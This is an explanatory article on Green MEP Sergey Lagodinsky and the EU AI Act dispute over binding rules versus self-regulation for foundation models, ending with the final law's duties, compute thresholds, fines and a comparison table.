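# Sergey Lagodinsky and binding rules for foundation models in the EU AI Act

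## Lagodinsky's role and Parliament's position of June 2023

Sergey Lagodinsky is a German Green member of the European Parliament and one of the negotiators of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Late in 2023, a dispute arose in the negotiations over foundation models, which are AI models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy wanted the companies that build these models to write their own codes of conduct, while Lagodinsky wanted legal duties. Parliament had already voted for legal duties in June 2023, so he was largely defending an existing text.

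EU laws start with a draft from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, each draft amendments, and neither can pass the law without the other. Parliament staff described the two as "on equal footing" in an early briefing, *Artificial intelligence act*. Once both have a position, their negotiators meet with the Commission to agree on a common text, in talks known as trilogues.

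Two parliamentary committees shared the AI Act: Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). Their rapporteurs, or lead negotiators, were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, for IMCO and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, for LIBE, as Euronews (2023) reported. The other political groups followed the file through shadow rapporteurs. Those for Greens/EFA, the group of Greens and regionalist parties, were the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak in IMCO and Lagodinsky in LIBE. *Sergey Lagodinsky*, a short profile from the Heinrich Böll Stiftung, the foundation close to the German Greens, describes the two as negotiating the Act together for the group.

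A shadow rapporteur brings the group's demands to the rapporteurs, negotiates the wording of compromises and advises colleagues how to vote. In the plenary debate of 13 June 2023 (European Parliament, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023), Commissioner Margrethe Vestager credited rapporteurs and shadows with forging a compromise out of 3,300 amendments, and van Sparrentak spoke of a year and a half and hundreds of hours of negotiations. But a shadow rapporteur has no veto, casts one vote like any other member, and cannot bind the group. Lagodinsky met that last limit in the same debate, because the centre-right EPP group had negotiated the compromise through its own shadows and then asked for separate votes on exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition. He asked the EPP's Andreas Schwab whether it was all right to stab his own negotiators in the back. Schwab answered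 that the group had asked for the same separate votes in committee.

The negotiators did most of this bargaining in private, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which clauses on foundation models Lagodinsky influenced. It is safer to attribute them to Parliament.

### A law built around uses

The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) on 21 April of that year, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. The proposal classified AI by how people use it. According to the outline that the Council of the European Union circulated for comment, it contained a list of prohibited practices, requirements for "high-risk" systems, and transparency rules for systems that interact with people, detect their emotions or generate images, audio and video.

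Most of the requirements applied to high-risk systems. Whether a system was high-risk, and what was required of it, depended on its "intended purpose", meaning the use for which a provider supplies it. A provider, under the Act, is whoever develops a system or model and places it on the EU market. One listed purpose was helping a judge to research facts and law. A company selling such a tool would have had to show, among other things, that its training data were relevant, free of errors and complete in view of that purpose.

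A large language model has no such purpose. The same model can draft court rulings, recipes and computer code, and its maker need not name any of these as the intended use, so the training data cannot be checked against one. If a small firm builds a tool for judges on top of the model, that firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is then responsible for data it never saw and design choices it could not influence, while the company that made those choices has few obligations. Governments saw this problem as early as 2021, when a compromise text of the Council of the European Union added an article clarifying that general-purpose systems have no intended purpose within the meaning of the law. The clarification was accurate, but it left the makers of such systems further from the high-risk duties than before.

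ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the gap in the text hard to ignore. Benifei said in the June debate that the text had not previously covered systems like it, and Tudorache admitted that generative AI had taken him "by surprise and by storm". In mid-April 2023, Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) reported that shadow rapporteurs had few negotiating dates left and knew that the law would cover such models, but not yet how.

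A few days later, twelve of the members working on the Act, including Lagodinsky, published an open letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). Inquirer News' *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023) dates it to Monday 17 April. The letter responded to a call for a six-month moratorium on developing powerful AI by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on the risks of powerful technology. The signatories shared some of the institute's concerns but rejected its more alarmist statements. They asked for a summit convened by Ursula von der Leyen and Joe Biden, restraint from non-democratic countries, and more openness from the laboratories. They also wrote that the Act was meant for specific high-risk uses and needed a complementary set of rules for general-purpose AI, and that they were determined to provide, within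 the Act, rules "specifically tailored to foundation models".

Lagodinsky's signature is good evidence that he backed statutory rules for foundation models seven months before the dispute with the three governments. It is weaker evidence of how strict he wanted them to be, because members of the EPP and the conservative ECR group signed the same letter, which does not mention fines, audits or which companies the rules should cover.

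### Article 28b

The IMCO and LIBE committees agreed their text on 11 May 2023. *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023), a post on the blog Inside Privacy, called the duties for foundation models perhaps the most significant change from the Commission and Council drafts. The full Parliament adopted the text on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The minutes, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), record that members then referred the file back to committee for negotiations. Agence Europe reported that the first trilogue began that evening. The vote set Parliament's negotiating mandate but did not yet impose any duties on companies.

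The duties were in a new Article 28b of Parliament's text, later published in the Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024). They applied to every provider of a foundation model, defined as a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. They applied whether the provider sold the model on its own, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or released it under an open-source licence. Parliament exempted many open-source AI components from the Act but expressly denied that exemption to foundation models. The definition excluded narrower pre-trained models that could not be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Parliament also defined "large training runs" as those above a very high threshold of computing power, but did not use the term in Article 28b, so a start-up had to meet the same requirements as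 the largest American laboratory before putting a model on the market.

First, a provider had to demonstrate, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It had to do this before and throughout development, using suitable methods such as consulting independent experts. It also had to document any risks it could not remove.

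Providers also had to use only datasets under appropriate governance, which meant in particular checking whether the sources were suitable, looking for biases and mitigating them. Throughout its lifecycle, the model had to reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, "corrigibility" (roughly, how easily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity. Providers had to check this through extensive testing and documented analysis, and through methods such as model evaluation with outside experts.

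Parliament's position would have required providers to apply standards for reducing energy use, resource use and waste once such standards existed. Providers would also have had to build models so that their energy and resource consumption could be measured and logged.

Parliament's text also required the model's provider to write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions, so that companies building on the model, such as a small firm making a tool for judges, could meet their own obligations. The provider had to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years. Parliament added in the preamble that a provider offering its model as a service, for example through a programming interface, should cooperate with those companies for as long as the service lasted, unless it gave them what they needed to comply on their own.

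Providers also needed a quality management system and had to register each model in an EU database. Registration required them to list the data sources, the computing power and training time used, benchmark results, internal and external test results, and known risks, and to explain why any remaining risks could not be mitigated.

For generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, Parliament added three duties:

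- telling people that they are dealing with an AI system;
- training and designing the model with adequate safeguards against content that breaks EU law;
- publishing a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

These bound the original provider and also any company that turned someone else's foundation model into a generative system.

The first three duties for foundation model providers use the word "appropriate" six times, and companies would have had to wait for technical standards and Commission guidelines to learn what it meant. Parliament also stated in the preamble that the duties did not make foundation models high-risk systems. In the debate, Svenja Hahn, Renew's shadow rapporteur, presented this as a deliberate choice of quality standards over bans or a high-risk label. Providers would have had a legal duty to assess themselves properly, but no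 outside body would have had to certify a model before release. Parliament said this was because expertise was lacking and methods for third-party audits were still under development, so the assessment would largely have been left to providers.

Some critics, including Filip Konopczyński of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, saw Article 28b as a retreat from an earlier approach that treated general-purpose systems much like high-risk ones. In his slides, *General purpose, generative or foundation*, Konopczyński (2023) said the change was most likely due to lobbying by digital companies, but his evidence of motive was second-hand, from a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Article 28b lacked a large loophole that Konopczyński himself identified in the earlier approach, which let providers avoid mandatory compliance by excluding high-risk uses in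 their instructions, unless they learned that customers were ignoring them.

A breach could cost a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, so the percentage set the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. This was mild compared with Parliament's ceilings of €40 million or 7% for prohibited practices and €20 million or 4% for failures of data governance or transparency in high-risk systems. Parliament had also halved the Commission's general ceiling of €20 million or 4%, which would otherwise have applied. National authorities were to investigate breaches and impose fines. If a suspected infringement affected at least 45 million people in more than one country, they could run a joint investigation coordinated by a new EU AI Office. In setting a fine, they had to consider whether the company adhered to an approved code of conduct,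 so adherence could reduce the fine but did not remove the company's obligations.

### What Lagodinsky said in June 2023

Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023), a press release published on the day of the vote, contains separate statements from the group's two shadow rapporteurs. It was van Sparrentak who addressed foundation models, crediting Parliament with being first to demand "strict and binding rules" for systems such as ChatGPT and the image generator Dall-E. Lagodinsky spoke about fundamental rights. He welcomed Parliament's requirement that organisations deploying high-risk systems assess the impact on those rights, and he called the bans on biometric mass surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing "a big win for our group". Overall he found "a reasonable balance between responsible regulation and appropriate incentives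 for innovation".

Claims of credit in such releases need some caution. The S&D Group's *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence* counted the ban on real-time facial recognition in public spaces among the group's own achievements. Two days later, Greens/EFA's *Debriefing of the June 2023 plenary session* (2023) listed environmental standards, fundamental rights and the surveillance ban as the group's gains, but did not include foundation models.

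Lagodinsky's speech in the plenary debate, given in German, had the same emphasis. He said that consumers needed to be able to trust AI, that businesses needed reliable guidelines, and that lawmakers had to draw a line where AI endangered fundamental rights, discriminated or damaged the environment. He mocked software that supposedly detects whether Manfred Weber, the EPP's leader, is happy or cross. He also stressed that most applications would not come under the rules, and called his position "technology realism", between optimism and pessimism. He did not mention foundation models in the speech or in his question to Schwab, which was about facial recognition in Russia.

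Other MEPs argued against relying on self-regulation, as Lagodinsky would in the autumn. Van Sparrentak told the chamber that Parliament was setting limits in law "instead of self-regulation" for large models such as ChatGPT. Tudorache said that hoping companies would regulate themselves was not enough to protect citizens, and reported overwhelming consensus on the new rules among all the political groups. Benifei welcomed voluntary schemes to prepare for the Act, including a code of conduct for generative AI then under discussion, but warned companies and governments not to treat them as a replacement for binding rules.

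## The dispute over self-regulation, November and December 2023

At a trilogue on 24 October 2023, Parliament's negotiators gave up part of what Parliament had voted for in June and moved towards a tiered approach, in which providers of the most powerful foundation models would have stricter duties than others. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, by the lawyers Kohn and van Neerven (2023), describes this as the end of Parliament's plan to apply the same rules to every provider.

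Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the member states, presented a draft on 5 November. It would have required every foundation model provider to document its model's performance and limits and to prove that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. The negotiators still disagreed about who should decide which models counted as most powerful. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted them in the Act itself because it considered the decision so important.

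### The walkout

On 9 November, within days of the draft, France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models in the Council's telecommunications working group. According to Table.Media's *Künstliche Intelligenz-Verordnung*, Parliament's representatives left a technical trilogue together on Friday 10 November because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate to negotiate.

Kohn and van Neerven instead place the early exit at the meeting of 9 November, which they say ended two hours ahead of schedule. The Friday is more likely, since the working group is a Council body in which Parliament has no seat. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German EPP member Axel Voss, also spoke of "last Friday as we in Parliament left the room" in an interview the following Wednesday with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said that on the Friday he would have given the Act at most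 a 10% chance of passing, but by Wednesday he was back to even odds.

Other governments still supported rules for foundation models, as Fortune (2023) reported, but the three objectors, France, Germany and Italy, were the EU's largest economies and had almost half of its population. The Council needed a qualified majority to pass the Act, meaning 55% of member states with 65% of the population. At least four states with more than 35% of the population could block it, so the three needed only one ally. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) concluded on 21 November that no qualified majority for statutory rules on foundation models was in sight.

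### What the three governments proposed

On 18 November, the three governments circulated a non-paper, an informal position document, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and rejected "un-tested norms", as quoted in Rinke's Reuters article *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*. They argued mainly that the risks of AI lie in how people apply it, so the law should regulate applications, not the technology itself.

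Under this plan, the developer of a foundation model would have published a model card, a technical data sheet covering the model's capabilities, limits, intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European governance body would have written guidelines for the cards and checked how developers used them. It would also have made suspected violations public, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. The codes were to follow principles the G7 countries had recently agreed on.

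The EU would have set up a sanctions regime only after systematic breaches of the codes and an analysis and impact assessment of the failures found, according to a Euractiv report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2023). Companies that used a model for a high-risk purpose would still have faced binding rules.

The meaning of "mandatory" was unclear. According to the Reuters report carried in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), the commitments were voluntary but binding on providers that signed up, so a company could presumably have declined. The governments wanted the code to cover both small and large providers, because customers might trust smaller European firms less if the code exempted them. In Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), Jascha Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody enforced it.

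A Parliament official, speaking anonymously to Euractiv, called the non-paper "a declaration of war". The shadow rapporteurs, including Lagodinsky, were due to meet on Monday 20 November, but the meeting was postponed to the next day.

### Lagodinsky's reply

Lagodinsky's known public response to the non-paper is two sentences in Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules*. He told the outlet that self-regulation "does not sufficiently reply to the concerns" raised by "high-impact AI systems". He called for "dependent and transparent, future-proof rules" (he presumably meant dependable) that would leave the technology enough room to develop in Europe, and said Parliament's proposal provided them.

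Lagodinsky wanted the rules set in law and thought a code of conduct was not enough, though he did not call codes useless. He also answered the governments' economic argument, claiming that binding rules were compatible with a European AI industry. He had similarly praised a "reasonable balance" in June.

He was less clear about which companies the rules should bind. He was defending Article 28b, which covered every provider of a foundation model, but negotiators in the autumn talks were using "high-impact" for the upper tier. He may have been ready to accept lighter duties for smaller models, as Parliament's negotiators already had, or he may have meant that foundation models in general have a large impact. He also did not explain in these two sentences why self-regulation would fail, so the detailed case for his position has to come from others.

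### The Greens in the German government

Lagodinsky was also contradicting a German government that included his own party, the Greens, in coalition with the Social Democrats and the liberal FDP. The most visible advocate of the non-paper was the digital minister, Volker Wissing of the FDP. But Reuters reported that Wissing's ministry shared responsibility for the subject with the economy ministry, headed by the Green Robert Habeck. Franziska Brantner, a Green and a junior minister under Habeck, told Reuters that "we have developed a proposal" that could balance the opportunities of AI against its risks.

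The German position predated the non-paper. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023) gives the minutes of the digital affairs committee's meeting on 8 November. At that meeting, the FDP's Maximilian Funke-Kaiser thanked Anna Christmann, a Green who was the economy ministry's commissioner for start-ups, for the government's stance on foundation models. He said the government understood that Europe should not over-regulate them. Christmann told the committee that some of the points under discussion were better suited to technical standards than to the Act.

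According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), Brantner told the same committee on 13 December that the initial push for the non-paper came from a meeting of the three countries' economy ministers in Rome, after which the German ministries worked on the text together. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry added that the paper was the whole government's and that no single ministry had written it. The Greens in Berlin therefore shared responsibility for the proposal. Nothing Brantner said suggests that the FDP had forced it on them, though a junior minister would be unlikely to say so in a public session.

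Brantner also told the committee that Germany had never wanted to keep foundation models out of the regulation altogether. She said the idea was for providers of smaller models to meet their obligations mainly through codes of practice. In the non-paper, the three governments had gone further and asked for codes instead of statutory rules for foundation models of any size. Meyer-Cabri's description in the same session was closer to the non-paper. He said the government had wanted mandatory self-regulation for models because that field was changing especially fast.

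Not all German Greens agreed with the ministry. Tabea Rößner, the Green chair of the committee, said on 8 November that her colleagues in the European Parliament had made very good proposals for a risk-based approach similar to the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on the largest online platforms. Her comparison suggests that the Greens in Brussels were also open to tiered rules. She backed their proposals but asked for a balanced and more flexible solution for foundation models, and she rejected a motion from the Left party to classify all of them as high-risk.

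### The arguments

Wissing told Reuters that Europe had to "regulate the applications and not the technology" if it wanted to be in the top league of AI. Under this approach, the same language model could help a shop write advertisements or a bank decide who gets a loan, and only the bank's use would call for strict rules. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, backed the three governments. Its statement *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) argued that the provider of a model can neither foresee nor fully prevent the effects of every application that others build on it.

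Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, drew the opposite conclusion. She argued that if a technology has so many uses that its maker cannot assess the risks, it is high-risk by definition. She spoke at a press briefing on 7 December, transcribed in Science Media Center Germany's *AI Act* (2023), and compared a flawed foundation model to a mountain spring contaminated with lead. Lawmakers could force every household to install a filter, she said, but cleaning up the spring would make more sense. Wachter wanted rules for applications as well, because a sound model can still be misused.

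Her comparison shows the weakest part of the governments' plan. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model can test the tool and restrict its use, but it cannot retrain the model. If the model is biased against some applicants, every company using it inherits the bias and has to find it on its own. Bareis argued that the non-paper would shift compliance and liability costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies.

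The governments' model cards would have partly addressed this problem by listing known biases and limits, but the recruitment company would still have had no legal means of getting a better model. The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 small companies and start-ups, largely agreed with the governments. It opposed the tiered approach and wanted the Act to focus on high-risk applications. But it also asked for a defined list of minimum requirements that developers would owe to the companies using their models, because without adequate documentation those companies faced a liability risk they could not manage. It added that large developers could afford to promise their customers protection from liability claims, which would strengthen their position in the market. Lighter rules for developers could therefore have hurt some of the small European developers they were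 supposed to help.

Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), raised a more basic objection at the December briefing, which was that a company can leave a voluntary code whenever it likes. He gave the example of Elon Musk's Twitter, which had withdrawn from the EU's voluntary code against disinformation earlier in 2023. The governments could reply that public exposure would deter violations, with sanctions to follow if it did not, and this might have worked for companies that cared about their reputation in Europe. But a company that has left a code can no longer break it, and the sanctions would come late because they would require systematic breaches and an impact assessment first.

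The economic argument mostly concerned two companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Kohn and van Neerven report that both feared a large disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors, which already had much more money, data and computing power. The main industry federations of Germany and France, BDI and MEDEF, also wrote to the negotiators to oppose the tiers.

Hacker answered with figures from a study by The Future Society, a think tank. A top-class model cost about €60 million to develop, and complying with Parliament's proposal would add about 1%, or €600,000. He said Mistral and Aleph Alpha could manage this, especially as the required practices, such as red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), were already common in the industry. Aleph Alpha had just secured funding commitments of about $500 million. The estimate is a good reply for companies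 of that size but a poor one for a start-up training a much cheaper model, because the fixed costs of testing and paperwork would take up a larger share of its budget. Article 28b, the text Lagodinsky praised, would have covered that start-up too, so the tiered approach was easier to defend on cost.

The industry also had concerns that are harder to quantify than direct costs. The German AI Association worried about the disclosure of trade secrets and about new copyright provisions, and Bitkom pointed to the EU's data protection law, which it said still caused legal uncertainty after five years. But European business was divided. Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini wrote in a Euronews opinion piece that the European Digital SME Alliance, with 45,000 business members, had advised governments to regulate foundation models.

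Both camps were uneasy about using computing power to separate the tiers. Bitkom objected that a model's size does not measure its risk, and it wanted to drop the tiers. Hacker thought the threshold Spain first proposed, 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, was so high that it would probably miss GPT-4 and other leading models of the time. He preferred 10^24. He also wanted safety and cybersecurity duties for models below the threshold, because they could also carry significant risks.

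The governments' best argument was probably about speed. Brantner told the Bundestag committee that codes could, with luck, be updated faster than legislation. Wissing said that a code agreed among the G7 would create equal conditions for companies and address risks that Europe could not control alone. Parliament's text also left details to be settled later, since Article 28b relied on words such as "appropriate" that standards would have to define. But lawmakers can keep the details flexible without making the duties voluntary, by writing the duties into the law and leaving the technical methods to a code that is easier to revise. The negotiators soon moved in this direction.

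### The compromise texts and the December trilogue

Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had suggested on 15 November that the deadlock might be broken by leaving the rules on foundation models out of the text and delegating them to a new EU body and later implementing acts. He added that delegating was "not the desired scenario".

On 19 November, a day after the governments circulated the non-paper, the Commission offered a compromise that kept two tiers but weakened the duties. Kohn and van Neerven report that it replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", which means roughly the same thing. All providers would have to document how their models worked, using the model cards that the three governments had proposed for self-regulation. Models with systemic risk, measured at first by the computing power used to train them, would face additional monitoring.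 The Commission would also draw up non-binding codes of practice to help providers comply. The text did not mention sanctions.

Members of Parliament discussed this proposal with the Council and the Commission on 21 November without reaching agreement, but it became the new basis for negotiation. Another technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Spain proposed a further compromise on 28 November, and the member states' ambassadors were to discuss the issue on 1 December. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy still did not support the Spanish approach.

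Meanwhile the German government came under pressure at home. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to it, warning that a weakened or failed Act without foundation models would be seen as "a historic failure". Two days later Germany's federal and state data protection authorities jointly opposed self-regulation, saying that legal uncertainty would unsettle citizens and companies.

The final trilogue began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December. Foundation models were one of three main disputes, along with police use of facial recognition and the division of enforcement between the EU and national authorities. Dragoș Tudorache, Parliament's other lead negotiator, had told the IAPP in November that foundation models were the most difficult of the three, and that the negotiators would have to solve them all in parallel. The negotiators settled foundation models first. Agence Europe reported that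 they had reached a provisional agreement on them by the time they paused at 1 p.m. on Thursday, after 22 hours. Bans on certain uses of AI and biometric identification took longer, and the negotiators closed the whole deal on Friday night. The EU's internal market commissioner put the length of the talks at 37 hours in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023).

The three governments did not take part directly in these talks. Brantner explained to the Bundestag committee that member states agree on a mandate beforehand and the presidency negotiates on their behalf. The three governments could still have tried to block the result when it came back to the Council for approval.

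Opinions differed on whether the non-paper had worked. Hacker said during the talks that the three governments' fundamental opposition to binding rules had apparently failed, and he expected a deal based on Spain's text of 28 November. Reinhard Brandl, a member of the conservative opposition in the Bundestag, told Brantner that most of the non-paper had not made it into the result. She disagreed, saying it had made a very noticeable difference. Hacker judged the deal against the governments' demand for no statutory rules, while Brantner compared it with Parliament's and the Council's starting positions.

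## What the final law requires and how far it matches Lagodinsky's position

Parliament approved the final AI Act on 13 March 2024. Parliament and the Council adopted it as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, dated 13 June, and it appeared in the Official Journal a month later. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the term that replaced "foundation models" in the November drafts. Every provider of such a model must document it and respect copyright, but only providers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce the risks. Lagodinsky therefore got the legal duties he had asked for, though for most models they are much lighter than those in Article 28b.

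### Duties for every provider

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the official wording of every provider's four main duties. A provider must write technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and provide it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises GPAI models. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise works whose owners have reserved their rights against text and data mining. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

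An annex requires the technical documentation to state at least the model's architecture and number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), where the training data came from, how the provider checked it for biases, and how much energy the model consumed, or an estimate. Much of this could also have gone into the model cards that France, Germany and Italy proposed. But the provider does not have to publish it, and may protect trade secrets in what it gives to its customers. A small firm making a tool for judges can therefore learn about a model's limits before building on it, but cannot require the provider to fix them.

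Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights, architecture and usage information, need not write either set of documentation. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary, which makes sense because a model's weights reveal little about its training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Parliament had refused any such exemption for foundation models in June 2023.

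These duties also apply to a company that offers its model only inside its own chatbot. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out in *Obligations on GPAI providers* that a developer who builds its model into its own system and sells that system has also placed the model on the market. Unless the model qualifies for the open-source exemption, Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the technical documentation for ten years.

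### Models with systemic risk

The Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, ties systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities". The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to the products that others build on the model. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to the preamble in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*.

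The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter this tier. The first is by having high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The second is by a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, made on the Commission's own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the number of users. It presumes a high impact on the market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

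Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a provider can estimate it before training starts. Benchmark results come later and are harder to interpret. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* identifies the uncertainty of benchmarking methods as a problem with the December agreement. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that a training run at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and said that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk.

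A fixed threshold fits the Act's definition less well over time. If computing gets cheaper, more models will cross 10^25, including some well behind the most advanced ones. If training methods improve, a model below the threshold may be as capable as an older one above it. The legislators anticipated both problems and told the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary. Parliament got the criteria written into the Act, as it had wanted in the autumn, with the Commission responsible for updates.

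Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used, but the Commission can reject the argument. Providers in this tier have four further duties under Article 55:

- evaluating the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red teaming;
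- assessing and mitigating systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- recording serious incidents and possible remedies, and reporting them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protecting the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The Act does not require outside testers. Recital 114 in its preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, so a provider may be able to do all of it in-house. Under Article 92, however, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, either to judge compliance when the provider's documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model.

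### Codes, fines and dates

The AI Office encourages and facilitates codes of practice, which providers and national authorities can help draw up. The codes must cover the duties in both Article 53 and Article 55, but providers of models without systemic risk can limit themselves to the part on Article 53. The Commission can approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

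Signing the code of practice is voluntary for providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider can rely on a code to show that it meets its duties until a harmonised European standard exists. A provider that follows neither must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies. This answers Philipp Hacker's objection that companies can simply leave a voluntary code, because a provider that leaves still has the same legal duties and loses a convenient way of proving that it meets them.

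The legislators also included a fallback in case the code failed. The code was due by 2 May 2025, and Article 56 allowed the Commission to set common rules itself if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025. France, Germany and Italy had instead wanted codes to come before binding rules.

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules. The Commission can also fine providers for supplying misleading information or refusing access for an evaluation. It must hear the provider first and take into account any commitments the provider made in a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

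The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose these fines until a year later. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 had until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, did not change Articles 51, 53 and 101.

### Two models under three texts

Developers commonly estimate the computing power needed to train a language model as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to adjust the parameters.

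Suppose that two companies each train a model on 15 trillion tokens, one with 70 billion parameters and the other with 400 billion:

- 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations
- 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The smaller model uses 63% of the threshold amount of compute, and the larger one uses 3.6 times the threshold. With this much data, a model would cross the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model could also cross it at its current size if the company trained it on 24 trillion tokens. Under the preamble, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data also count towards total compute.

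Under Parliament's text of June 2023, both companies would have had to meet all the duties in Article 28b, from reducing risks to registering the model. They would also have had to meet the additional duties for generative AI, because both models generate text.

*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, the 2023 non-paper by Italy, France and Germany, also made no distinction by size. Each company would have published a model card if it had signed the code. The card could have included the number of parameters and the results of red teaming. Neither company would have faced fines at first.

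Under the final law, the company with the 70-billion model has only the duties in Article 53, unless the Commission decides that the model poses a systemic risk. If the company releases the model as open source, it mainly has to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The company with the 400-billion model has to notify the Commission and meet all the duties in Articles 53 and 55, whether or not the model is open source.

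The final law sets higher maximum fines for model providers than the text Lagodinsky defended. For a provider with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine under Article 101 would be €300 million. Parliament's text would have allowed €200 million, because it capped fines for breaches of Article 28b at 2% of turnover.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 | Outcome |
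|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding law | Codes of conduct, binding on signatories | Binding law | Follows Parliament |
| Models covered | All foundation models, including open source | All foundation models, through the codes | All GPAI models, in two tiers, with a partial open-source exemption | Gives way on equal duties and open source |
| Risk duties | All providers identify, reduce and document risks | Model card describing capabilities and limits | Only providers of systemic-risk models assess and mitigate risks | Follows Parliament for the top tier, gives way below it |
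| Training-data transparency | Public summary of copyrighted material for generative models; data sources in an EU database | No separate public summary | Public summary of training content for all models; no database entry | Mostly follows Parliament |
| Outside testing | Independent experts named as a suitable method | No duty to use outside testers | Internal or external testing for the top tier; Commission can appoint its own experts | Weaker for smaller models, with a new power for the Commission |
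| Sanctions | Up to €10 million or 2% of turnover | None at first | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Goes beyond Parliament |
| Role of codes | Can reduce a fine | Replace legal duties | Help providers prove compliance; commitments count when setting a fine | Takes up part of the governments' idea |

After the December deal, Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed on models. This is right about legal force and sanctions, but for models below the threshold the result is closer to the non-paper. The company with the 70-billion model mainly has to describe the model and how it works in writing, which is roughly what the governments wanted from a model card. But it must do so by law, must also deal with copyright, and risks a fine if it fails to comply. Franziska Brantner therefore had a point when she told the Bundestag that the non-paper had made a noticeable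 difference.

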